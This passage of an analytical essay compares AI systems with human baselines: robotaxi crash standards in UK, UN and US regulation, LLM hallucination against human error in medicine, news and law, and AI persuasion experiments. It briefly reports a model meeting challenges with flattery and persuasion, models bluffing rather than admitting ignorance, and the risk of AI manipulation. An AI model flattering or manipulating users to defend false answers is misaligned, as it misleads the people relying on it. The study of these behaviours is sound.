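In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026) argues that Waymo chose the wrong human driver as its baseline. A careful and competent driver adjusts to the risks that are already visible, such as children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars. Koopman writes that a child appearing from between vehicles in these conditions is "not an exotic, unexpected event". A driver who expects it slows down before that child comes into view.

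Koopman makes the same objection to a claim by Zoox, another robotaxi company. Six days before the Santa Monica collision, a Zoox car hit a door that the driver of a parked vehicle had just opened, and the company said contact was unavoidable. Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have expected the door to open and moved over or slowed down. Someone who has just parked on a busy shopping street will probably get out soon.

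A slightly slower approach could have prevented the collision in Santa Monica. The Waymo had enough room to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph. Because braking distance rises with the square of speed, it could have stopped in the same room from about 15.9 mph (the square root of 17² − 6²). At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, it would have stopped before reaching her.

A person would have had to drive more slowly than that to stop in time. Suppose a driver needs one second to start braking and would have hit the girl at 14 mph after approaching at 17 mph. With the same warning, that driver could have stopped from about 13 mph. These calculations are rough because they assume constant hard braking and treat the girl as standing still. She was crossing from the car's left, and it hit her near its right headlight, so a slower car would also have given her more time to get clear.

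An ordinary driver who approached at 13 mph might therefore have avoided a collision that Waymo's faster reactions only made less severe. But nobody has published evidence of how fast careful drivers pass that school at drop-off time. The Waymo was driving 8 mph below the limit, and many human drivers would have gone faster.

In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Koopman observes that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but worse safety records. The article also reports that Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, wants Waymo to release its video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged. If the car could see her getting out of the vehicle, the conflict arguably began earlier than Waymo's account suggests.

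NHTSA is investigating a question close to Koopman's. On 28 January it opened a preliminary evaluation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to posted speed limits. It asked Waymo how often its cars pass through school zones, how they recognize those zones and how they detect groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers. NTSB had not determined the cause of the crash as of September 2026, and NHTSA has not announced a finding.

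### Objections to the careful-driver standard

*Better Than Whom?* (2026), an article in Changing Lanes, a newsletter that favours driverless cars, argues that Koopman's standard has several problems, some more serious than others.

One worry about this comparison is hindsight. After any crash, somebody can say the car should have been going more slowly, because at a low enough speed it would have stopped. Regulators who reasoned like that could never clear a driverless car. The newsletter's author thinks this worry is weak in the Santa Monica case, because any experienced driver would have recognised the signs of danger on that street before the girl appeared.

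A related problem is that nobody has defined reasonable care in advance. Two professional drivers may pass the same school at different speeds without either doing anything wrong. Courts usually decide what was reasonable only after an accident, but software developers need to know beforehand. The author points out that pilots and doctors also use discretion, and that their professions have developed standards for judging it. The author suggests fixed rules for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones during school hours, and full disclosure after crashes elsewhere.

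A regulator could base such rules on data. Before any crash, it could record how fast driving examiners pass schools at drop-off time, and require driverless cars to go no faster than most of them. Researchers could also start the NIEON simulation ten seconds earlier and let the reference driver choose a speed. They would need good evidence about the way careful drivers approach hazards they can't yet see, which is harder to collect than data on reaction times.

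The newsletter also warns that each explanation a company gives after a crash may become a rule. Companies might then keep their cars off complicated streets, where any single incident is hard to defend, even if the cars are safer there on average. The author therefore wants regulators to state plainly that a bad outcome doesn't prove fault. The author is less worried that investigators can examine a car's records but not a human driver's mind, since they would be right to examine what a driver was thinking before a crash if they could.

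The author finds the harm caused by delay the hardest objection to dismiss. While a company works to meet a higher standard, people who may be drunk, tired or distracted drive the miles its cars could have driven. But this argument would justify releasing any system that was safer than average, however badly it drove around children.

The downside of a higher standard also depends on what it requires. An operator can slow its cars near schools without keeping the whole fleet off the road. A car that drives 300 feet at 13 mph instead of 17 mph arrives less than four seconds later. Under the British ALARP rule, an operator would struggle to show that such a small delay was grossly disproportionate to the risk of hitting a child. The argument from delay is much stronger against demands that would take years to meet.

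### The "careful and competent" driver in British law

British law already judges human drivers against the standard of a careful and competent driver, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026). It has been harder to decide whether to apply that standard to machines and how to test whether they meet it.

In January 2022, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, reported on three possible standards. They would treat the Santa Monica collision quite differently:

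| Standard for a driverless car | What would matter in Santa Monica |
|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | Whether such a driver would have approached more slowly |
| As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident | Whether the car was at fault |
| Overall, safer than the average human driver | The fleet's whole record, which one minor injury hardly changes |

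People who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions therefore recommended that ministers choose and publish a standard.

Parliament narrowed the choice of baseline in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires ministers to write safety principles with two aims. Driverless cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer than they would be without driverless cars. Because the second aim compares roads with and without these cars, ministers have to consider the average driver as well as the careful one.

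The Act allows a higher standard than that of a careful and competent driver. In the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened on 17 June, ministers proposed not to set one. They argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that one would go beyond international rules and delay the safety benefits. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured a careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it.

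Several of the June draft's ten principles cover what happens before a conflict. A driverless car should predict hazards and respond to them proactively, adapt to road conditions, and take particular care around children and other vulnerable people. A company applying to run cars under these principles could not rely on braking speed alone. If it compares its cars with human drivers, the data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

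Ministers rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British fleets will be too small for some time to show whether they meet such a target, and crash figures are available only after a car is on the road. The draft instead relies on behaviour that examiners can test beforehand. The government assumes that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will make the roads safer overall.

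Passing a driving test is better evidence of general driving ability in a person than in software. A person who passes can usually cope with situations the test didn't cover, because people who handle one junction well tend to handle others well too. A car could pass the same test and still misread a signal that any human examiner would assume it could read. The draft partly allows for this by requiring cars to stay within the limits of their design, but a behavioural test still needs to be backed by regular checks of what the cars do in service.

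The government also commissioned six public workshops. Participants gave the standard moderate support, and liked it more once they understood that it was above the level of the average driver. They found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous, and some suggested using Britain's advanced driving test as the benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority has considered a similar benchmark for lane-keeping systems, defining a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter a training course for driving examiners.

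The Act is law, but the principles were still a draft when the consultation opened.

### The United Nations regulations

International rules use almost the same phrase. The draft UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, requires them to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A UN forum on vehicle standards approved it in June 2026. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object within six months, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July. When the forum approved the draft, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it would take effect in about a month.

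Manufacturers will have a lot of freedom in how they show that they meet the standard. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of draft guidance, describes two broad approaches. A manufacturer can compare its system with a reference driver, as Waymo does with NIEON, or show that the system behaves as a careful driver would, as Britain proposes. It can also combine the two, and assessors should not presume that either is better. The manufacturer must explain how it chose its human driver and allow for differences between countries.

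An older rule, UN Regulation No. 157, took effect in 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It includes a reference driver with fixed reaction times and braking strength. When another vehicle cuts in, the reference driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, a hard stop. Assessors can expect a system to avoid any collision that this driver would have avoided.

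Because the numbers are fixed, two assessors with the same scenario should get the same answer, and every manufacturer is compared with the same driver. NIEON is probably more realistic because its reaction time varies with the situation, but it is much harder for an outsider to check. Both reference drivers start reacting only when the danger appears. This matters more on the streets Regulation No. 185 will cover than on motorways, where a car rarely has to allow for a child behind a parked vehicle.

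The newer regulation's flexibility makes sense for cars that must deal with schools, roadworks and ambulances, since no single set of reaction times could cover them all. But two manufacturers could meet the "competent and careful" standard with quite different drivers in mind. A purely reactive reference driver would leave out anticipation, which NHTSA is investigating in Santa Monica, so assessors should ask for evidence about that too.

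### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

A good average record is a better defense for a single unlucky collision than for a failure that keeps happening. Waymo's cars, for example, have repeatedly failed to stop for school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. In much of the United States, including Texas, drivers going either way on an undivided road must stop for these buses.

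NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the problem to a software release in August 2025. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new software changed how they predicted other vehicles' movements. Some cars would stop for a school bus, wrongly classify themselves as blocking it, and drive on while its lights were still flashing.

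The first known case happened on 22 September, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had probably been others. Waymo installed a fix across its fleet between 5 and 17 November. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, but no collisions.

Austin's school district eventually asked Waymo to stop running its cars when children were travelling to and from school. The district's letter listed 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing the road. NHTSA cited the letter when it asked Waymo for a response. In December, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still decided to issue a recall.

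The violations continued after the repair. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up children in Austin and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November NHTSA began examining whether the December recall had worked, because most of the known incidents came after Waymo said the repair was complete. That inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles.

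Waymo has said it is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman replies that the available data suggest they may be ten times worse, though he doesn't show his calculation. Settling this would require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet a stopped bus with its signals on, and how often they pass it. The five vehicles in Austin show that people break this law too, but not how many drivers stopped.

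Even if Waymo turns out to be right, a better average is a poor excuse for driving past school buses, because its cars don't avoid crashes at junctions by doing so. The company can fix the fault and keep the benefit, so the cars should be compared with the same cars after a repair. The average would be a better defence if the fault and the benefit were inseparable, for example if every way of making the cars wait for buses also made them more likely to cause rear-end crashes.

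The failed repair makes the decision harder. A regulator could order Waymo to stay off the relevant streets at school times until it finds a repair that works, but human drivers would then make some of those trips. At the Austin crash rates, moving a million miles from Waymo's cars to average human drivers would add about 2.7 injury crashes. A regulator might reasonably accept that increase for a few months to protect children at bus stops, but a citywide ban at all hours would be harder to justify.

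Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, looks for a particular behaviour or design fault that it can connect to a pattern of harm, and has not historically weighed that fault against the vehicle's overall record. Tesla, for example, had to recall software designed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Carmakers take a similar approach under ISO 26262, the industry's standard for electronic faults, listing the hazards and reducing each one until none poses an unreasonable risk.

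### The dispute over net risk

The opposing view is that the total amount of harm should decide whether driverless cars may operate. In 2017, a German government ethics commission said that licensing them could be justified only if they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers, "in other words a positive balance of risks". If they met that condition, the commission was willing to accept the technically unavoidable risks that remained. The German car industry has since treated a positive balance as its main test of acceptable safety.

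Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept that a positive balance is necessary but say it is not enough. They imagine driverless cars that halve the number of road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. They don't expect this to happen, but use the example to argue that most people also care about who gets hurt and whether the car was breaking the law.

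One version of this problem is called risk transfer. A self-driving car might save many of its occupants while killing more pedestrians, who don't benefit from riding in it. A European Commission report in 2020 recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than before, and Britain's draft principles rule out a disproportionate increase for any group. Waymo reports 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which doesn't suggest a transfer of risk to pedestrians in general. A regulator would still need separate figures for children near schools.

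By including the benefits of a car's other safety features, net figures can also make its software look safer than it is, as Tesla's comparison with the average American driver does. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy and warn that it can hide software that makes a car less safe. They cite an analysis of one automated driving feature in which early users crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than off, even though their cars still did much better than the average American vehicle.

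Their criticism is strongest when a company could prevent a pattern of harm at a reasonable cost, and weaker as a reason to keep a safer system off the road. The victims of a driverless car appear in the news, while nobody can identify the people who would have died if human drivers had made the same trips. If regulators judged cars only one crash at a time, they would overlook the deaths the cars prevented. They can avoid this by using the fleet's record to decide whether the cars may operate, and individual failures to decide what the company must repair.

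Courts, unlike regulators, must decide whether a company owes something to a particular injured person. A judge could ask what a reasonable, attentive human driver would have done and hold the company liable if its car did worse. Under that approach, the company couldn't defend itself by pointing to its other cars' safety record, just as a surgeon can't answer a negligence claim by listing successful operations.

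Several respondents to Britain's call for evidence said that even a careful human driver is too low a standard for machines that have better sensors and never get tired or drunk. The British government also wants to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on its roads by 65% by 2035, which would soon make today's average driver an outdated baseline. Ministers reply that the careful and competent driver is already well above average.

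Opinions differ widely on how much safer than human drivers self-driving cars should be. Koopman and Widen cite a report that argued for releasing them once they were 10% safer, and a survey-based study in which people considered cars four or five times as safe tolerable and cars a hundred times as safe broadly acceptable. In *Redefining Safety*, they add that human-driven cars are far more dangerous than public transport. If robotaxis were only as safe as human drivers and drew passengers mainly from buses and trains, they could increase deaths.

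## Hallucination compared with human error, databases and silence

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told journalists he suspected that AI models hallucinate (present false or unsupported statements as fact) less often than people do, though "in more surprising ways". He also said that it depends on how you measure it, according to BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*, a reprint of TechCrunch's report. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) adds that he cited tests in which Claude models beat people at factual quizzes.

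A quiz covers only a small part of what people use models for. To test the claim on a job such as writing medical notes, researchers would have to give people and models the same task and information, and judge both by the same definition of error and severity scale.

Comparing hallucination with human error also requires a unit of exposure, and there is no obvious equivalent of miles driven. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study of AI-written medical notes in which 1.47% of sentences contained a hallucination. If a note has 20 sentences and the errors are independent, about 26% of notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁰). Under those assumptions, a vendor could correctly quote 1.47% and a critic 26% for the same notes.

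### Five kinds of error

A single hallucination rate can combine errors that differ in how much harm they do and how easily a reader can catch them. Some rates also leave out omissions, which can be just as dangerous. In the hospital's medical notes, the main kinds might look like this:

| Error | Example | How a reader could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The note cites a specialist's letter that doesn't exist | Look for the letter |
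| Misquotation | The letter exists but doesn't give the advice in the note | Read the letter |
| Wrong detail | The dose is 50 mg instead of 15 mg | Check the recording |
| Omission | The patient mentioned an allergy, but the note doesn't | Listen to the whole consultation |
| Misplaced confidence | The doctor thought a heart attack unlikely, but the note rules it out | Compare the note with the doctor's words |

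Omissions are the hardest errors to find because nothing in the note looks wrong. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are by far the most common error in AI-written notes.

Amodei's word "surprising" best fits invented sources and misplaced confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Most people would say they didn't know a stranger's birthday.

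People do bluff in some settings, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares the model to a student who writes down any plausible name in an exam because a blank would certainly score nothing. On this view, the guess is quite human, but making it outside an exam is odd. A model may also defend its guess. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged answers they thought were wrong, and the model responded with flattery and other persuasion techniques.

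### How often people get facts wrong

Some of the best human data concerns misquotation. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 references in medical writing against their sources. It estimates that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. One minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A major error might be citing a paper for a claim about a disease the paper never mentions.

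At that rate, an article with 40 citations would seriously misrepresent the source in about three of them. The authors had the sources available and plenty of time, and many of the articles went through peer review. The error rate has not improved since the 1980s, but it varies widely between studies, so 8.0% is a rough guide to any particular journal.

Newspapers seem to make even more errors, although the measure is looser. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) describes an American study that sent articles to the people quoted in them and got 3,287 replies. Respondents found at least one factual error in 48% of the articles. They said 21.0% misquoted somebody, 14.7% had a wrong headline and 12.9% contained a wrong number.

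A politician who regrets a remark may claim that the reporter misquoted it, and earlier research found that reporters often disagreed with their sources about what counted as an error. Porlezza and colleagues also cite an Irish study in which researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29, so the high error rate isn't just the result of sources disputing accurate reports. But only 3.4% of the people quoted in Irish newspapers rated the errors they found as serious.

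Published corrections would give a far lower error rate because they miss nearly all mistakes. Maier followed up factual errors that people had reported to ten American newspapers and found that 97% went uncorrected. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) uses corrections to identify the kinds of mistakes journalists make, which is reasonable if newspapers correct all kinds about equally often.

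None of this research gives a rate for invented sources. Such sources are not new. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* quotes a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* who warned that the sources cited in medical writing were "occasionally even imaginary". But if people invent sources only occasionally, a model could make fewer errors than people overall and still invent sources far more often.

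### The broadcasters' study of AI news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest studies of AI answers about the news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reports that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% contained major factual errors.

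These results suggest that people shouldn't rely on the assistants for news without checking. They don't show whether the assistants are worse than people, because no people answered the same questions. Nor do they show that AI is more accurate than journalists, even though the 20% is lower than the 48% for American newspapers. The 20% covers only major errors that journalists found in short answers, while the 48% covers errors of any size that people found in whole articles that quoted them.

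The broadcasters could have asked journalists to answer some of the questions in the same format, then mixed their answers with the AI ones without telling the raters which was which. This would also have addressed the concern that broadcasters may judge AI assistants harshly because the two compete for audiences.

Even then, journalists might not be the right baseline. Someone who asks an assistant about a news story might otherwise have read the article. Even an accurate summary will repeat a wrong number from the article, and the assistant will usually add errors of its own. But someone who would otherwise have read only the headline, or asked a friend, might end up better informed with the assistant.

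The study can support one strong criticism without any human baseline. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, but in fewer than 25% of each of the other assistants' answers. So most of Gemini's sourcing problems looked avoidable with the technology of the time, and Google could hardly have excused them by pointing to misquotations in newspapers.

### Doctors and models summarising the same patients

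Medical summaries allow a much closer comparison. For *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), researchers in San Francisco took 100 hospital stays and had GPT-4 Turbo write the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened to the patient. Doctors had already written their own versions. Hospital doctors then checked both against the patient's full notes, without knowing which was which, and rated how much harm each error could do. They found these errors per summary:

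| Error | Doctors | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Other inaccuracy | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Omission | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| Total | 1.82 | 2.91 |

The model hallucinated slightly less than the doctors did, though the difference could easily be due to chance. But it made 60% more errors in total, and omissions account for about four fifths of that gap. With k set to 1, a hospital would accept the model if it counted only hallucinations and reject it if it counted every error.

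Comparing severity leads to a third conclusion. The model's errors were, on average, about as harmful as the doctors'. Six of the model's errors and five of the doctors' could have caused permanent harm, too few to show which is safer. The raters judged the model's summaries more harmful overall, probably because they contained more errors, but rated the potential harm of both sets of summaries near the bottom of the scale.

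Some of the doctors' statements that were counted as hallucinations may have been true. The raters counted a statement as unsupported if it was missing from the notes, which would penalize a doctor who had treated the patient and knew things that nobody had written down.

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, avoided that problem. They gave recordings of 97 medical visits to an AI note-taker and to doctors who had not been there, so both had the same information. This time the AI did worse, with hallucinations in 31% of its notes and 20% of the doctors', according to raters who didn't know who had written each note. Although Palm works for the company that makes the AI, a bias in its favour is unlikely to explain a result against it. However, only one doctor in each specialty wrote the human notes, and doctors don't normally write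 notes from a recording.

The AI's notes were also more thorough, and raters preferred them to the doctors' notes by 47% to 39%. This preference may partly be a response to fluent writing. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that raters still judged human summaries more accurate to the source when they assessed accuracy separately from fluency.

Other studies disagree about who is more accurate, partly because they put the human writers in different conditions:

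- Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, compared one-sentence summaries of 99 patients. Raters gave GPT-4o 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and the doctors 3.40. The doctors had written theirs while working in a busy emergency department. The raters saw only the older records that the model had used, so anything a doctor had learned at the bedside could have looked like a mistake.
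- A study of American veterans' healthcare gave recordings of five staged visits to 11 AI note-takers and 18 clinicians. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher for every visit. The gap was especially wide when there was background noise or the clinician wore a mask.
- Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 pairs of Dutch summaries. Raters found GPT-4o about as accurate as the doctors but less complete. Both raters trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%.

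Models don't always omit more than people do. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and family doctors to summarise 70 invented patient records in about 100 words each. Raters found 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors', and GPT-4 was less likely to leave out something important.

These studies used models that are now old. A table in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* includes a 2026 study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hallucinated in only 2 of 100 clinical summaries but omitted something in 25. The study did not compare these with summaries by doctors. If newer models rarely hallucinate in this kind of work, a hospital that tracks only hallucinations will miss most of their errors.

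Raters miss errors too. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined summaries that human raters had marked as faithful to the source but in which five AI judges had all flagged at least one sentence. When a person checked each flagged sentence individually, between 50% and 89% were unfaithful, depending on the dataset. The comparison between human and AI errors still holds if raters miss the same share of both, but if they miss more of the AI's because its prose is smoother, the studies make AI look too good.

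The hospital would also need to know how many errors remain after a clinician has corrected the AI's draft. Taylor Anderson, a doctor who studies these tools, told Federal Practitioner that there was no research on the corrected notes that would go into patients' records.

### Databases that return only real records

A conventional legal database can only return cases that somebody has put into it. It may miss a relevant case or return one that a later court has overruled, but its rate of invented cases is practically zero. A lawyer who already uses one therefore has no reason to accept a tool that invents cases, even occasionally, just because people make mistakes too.

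Legal publishers now sell tools in which a language model searches a database and writes an answer from what it finds. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Newer versions may do better, but a model that searches real cases can still misdescribe them.

Simple conventional software can catch some of these errors by looking up every citation in a database and comparing every quotation word for word with the original. It is reasonable to demand a failure rate close to zero for citations and quotations, as it was for the note-taker's dose calculations.

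It is harder to check whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument, because somebody has to understand both. For this kind of error, lawyers are a better baseline than a database. Medical authors often misrepresent the papers they cite, so we shouldn't assume that lawyers' error rate is close to zero. An automatic check that a case exists could even make these errors harder to catch, because a lawyer who sees a green tick beside a citation may not open the case.

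### When declining to answer is better than guessing

A model can always avoid a false statement by declining to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have given models little reason to do so. Some errors are hard to avoid in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large collection of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they calculate that the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

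Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they looked at scored answers this way.

They propose telling the model in advance how costly a mistake is. Each question comes with a confidence threshold t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

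p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but the formula gives 3.) If a model has a 75% chance of being right, it gains an average of 0.75 points from being right and loses an average of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 from being wrong, so answering and staying silent have the same expected score.

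Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions (the figures are invented). Both know the answers to 60. The cautious model declines the other 40, while the other model guesses and gets 10 of them right:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Cautious model's score | Guessing model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

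The top row shows how most tests work. The guessing model would rank first, even though 30% of its answers are false and all of the cautious model's answers are true.

The penalty only encourages caution. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, points out that it doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. A model that assigns 95% confidence to its wrong answers will keep giving them at any threshold below 95%. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme treats all wrong answers as equally bad and fits single questions better than long pieces of writing.

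Scoring silence at zero also assumes that nothing good or bad follows from it. In practice, that depends on what the person does next. If silence leads to an outcome worth v points, and a wrong answer costs c, the model should answer only when:

p > (v + c) / (1 + c)

Suppose again that c = 3. If a worried patient would phone a nurse when the model stays silent, v might be 0.5, and the model should answer only if its confidence is at least 87.5%. If the patient has nobody else to ask and waiting is dangerous, v might be −0.5, and 62.5% would be enough. The right amount of caution therefore depends on the alternatives, as a chatbot's marginal risk does.

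In a medical note, an omission is often an error. A note-taker that leaves out every drug name it isn't sure of will hallucinate less but make more of these errors. It would do better to include the name and mark it as uncertain, so the clinician knows what to check.

### Invented citations in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023, lawyers who had used ChatGPT filed a document citing invented cases. Charlotin (2026) counts ten such citations in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. The judge wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but fined the lawyers $5,000. They had kept defending the cases after the court questioned whether they existed.

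By 10 October 2026, the database listed 2,184 cases worldwide, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. Its *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the same date, which is more than twice the 2025 pace.

These counts cannot show whether AI has made court filings less accurate. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so the error rate cannot be calculated. The rise could reflect more use of AI, more opponents checking citations, or both. The database also leaves out fake citations that had nothing to do with AI, so it provides no human baseline. Some of the errors it records are of kinds that lawyers made long before ChatGPT. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, notes that they include misrepresenting real cases and relying on outdated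 ones.

In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for its legal arguments after a reasonable inquiry. Judges therefore compare that lawyer with a careful one who checked the citations, whatever tool produced them. They don't need an error rate to decide whether the lawyer behaved properly, and a lawyer who proved that AI makes fewer mistakes than junior staff would still have to explain why nobody looked up the cases.

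This also helps explain why courts treat invented cases more severely than ordinary mistakes. A careful lawyer can misread a difficult judgment or copy the wrong page number, but citing a case that doesn't exist is strong evidence that the lawyer didn't check, because nobody can have read it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that courts have called the practice "an abuse of the adversary system".

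The penalties can now be much heavier than in 2023. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes a court that ordered a lawyer to pay the other side more than $55,000 for time spent on AI fabrications. The court also referred the lawyer to the Alabama State Bar and recommended that it find the lawyer incompetent to practise. According to UNC Law Library, one state is changing its court rules so that filings must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer who misquotes a case without using AI would also break that rule.

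Judging the lawyer doesn't settle whether the tool was good enough to sell. A vendor could prevent most invented citations with an automatic lookup, which would cost far less than having every customer check by hand. If courts penalise only the lawyers, vendors have less reason to build that lookup.

Many of the people who file invented citations aren't lawyers. Vaquill's counts imply that roughly 900 of the American cases did not involve a lawyer, and most of these presumably involved people representing themselves. Without a chatbot, they may make a worse argument or none at all, so AI could help them on balance even if it sometimes invents a case. But their opponents still have to pay somebody to search for that case. A court could reasonably be more lenient with these people than with lawyers, while still refusing to consider the invented citation.

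## Persuasion compared with human persuaders

The main worry with persuasion is that an AI system will be too good at it, whereas a legal research tool that invents a case is performing badly. Matching human performance is therefore a reason for concern if, for example, a chatbot can talk people into a bad investment as reliably as a skilled salesperson can. The same is true in tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

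The general acceptance rule still works, but R has to measure harm, and changing someone's mind is not always harmful. A chatbot that persuades a patient to take an effective medicine has helped. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a Google DeepMind article, King (2026) distinguishes beneficial persuasion from harmful manipulation. Beneficial persuasion uses facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest, while harmful manipulation exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices. A calm argument can also mislead people if its facts are false. Most experiments measure only how far opinions move, so a large effect could come from beneficial persuasion, manipulation or false claims.

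### How the baseline changes the result

Kobi Hackenburg, of Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, has led several of the largest experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a typed chat, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

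| Baseline | Baseline's own effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat on a non-political topic | 0 | about 13 |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points in every row, but its lead over the debaters is only about a third of its lead over the non-political chat. The top row shows how much influence a conversation with the AI has, while the other rows show how much a campaign would gain by using AI instead of people.

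A written message is another possible baseline. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier set of experiments, some participants read a 200-word argument by an AI model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. A test that used only written messages would therefore have underestimated how persuasive both models were.

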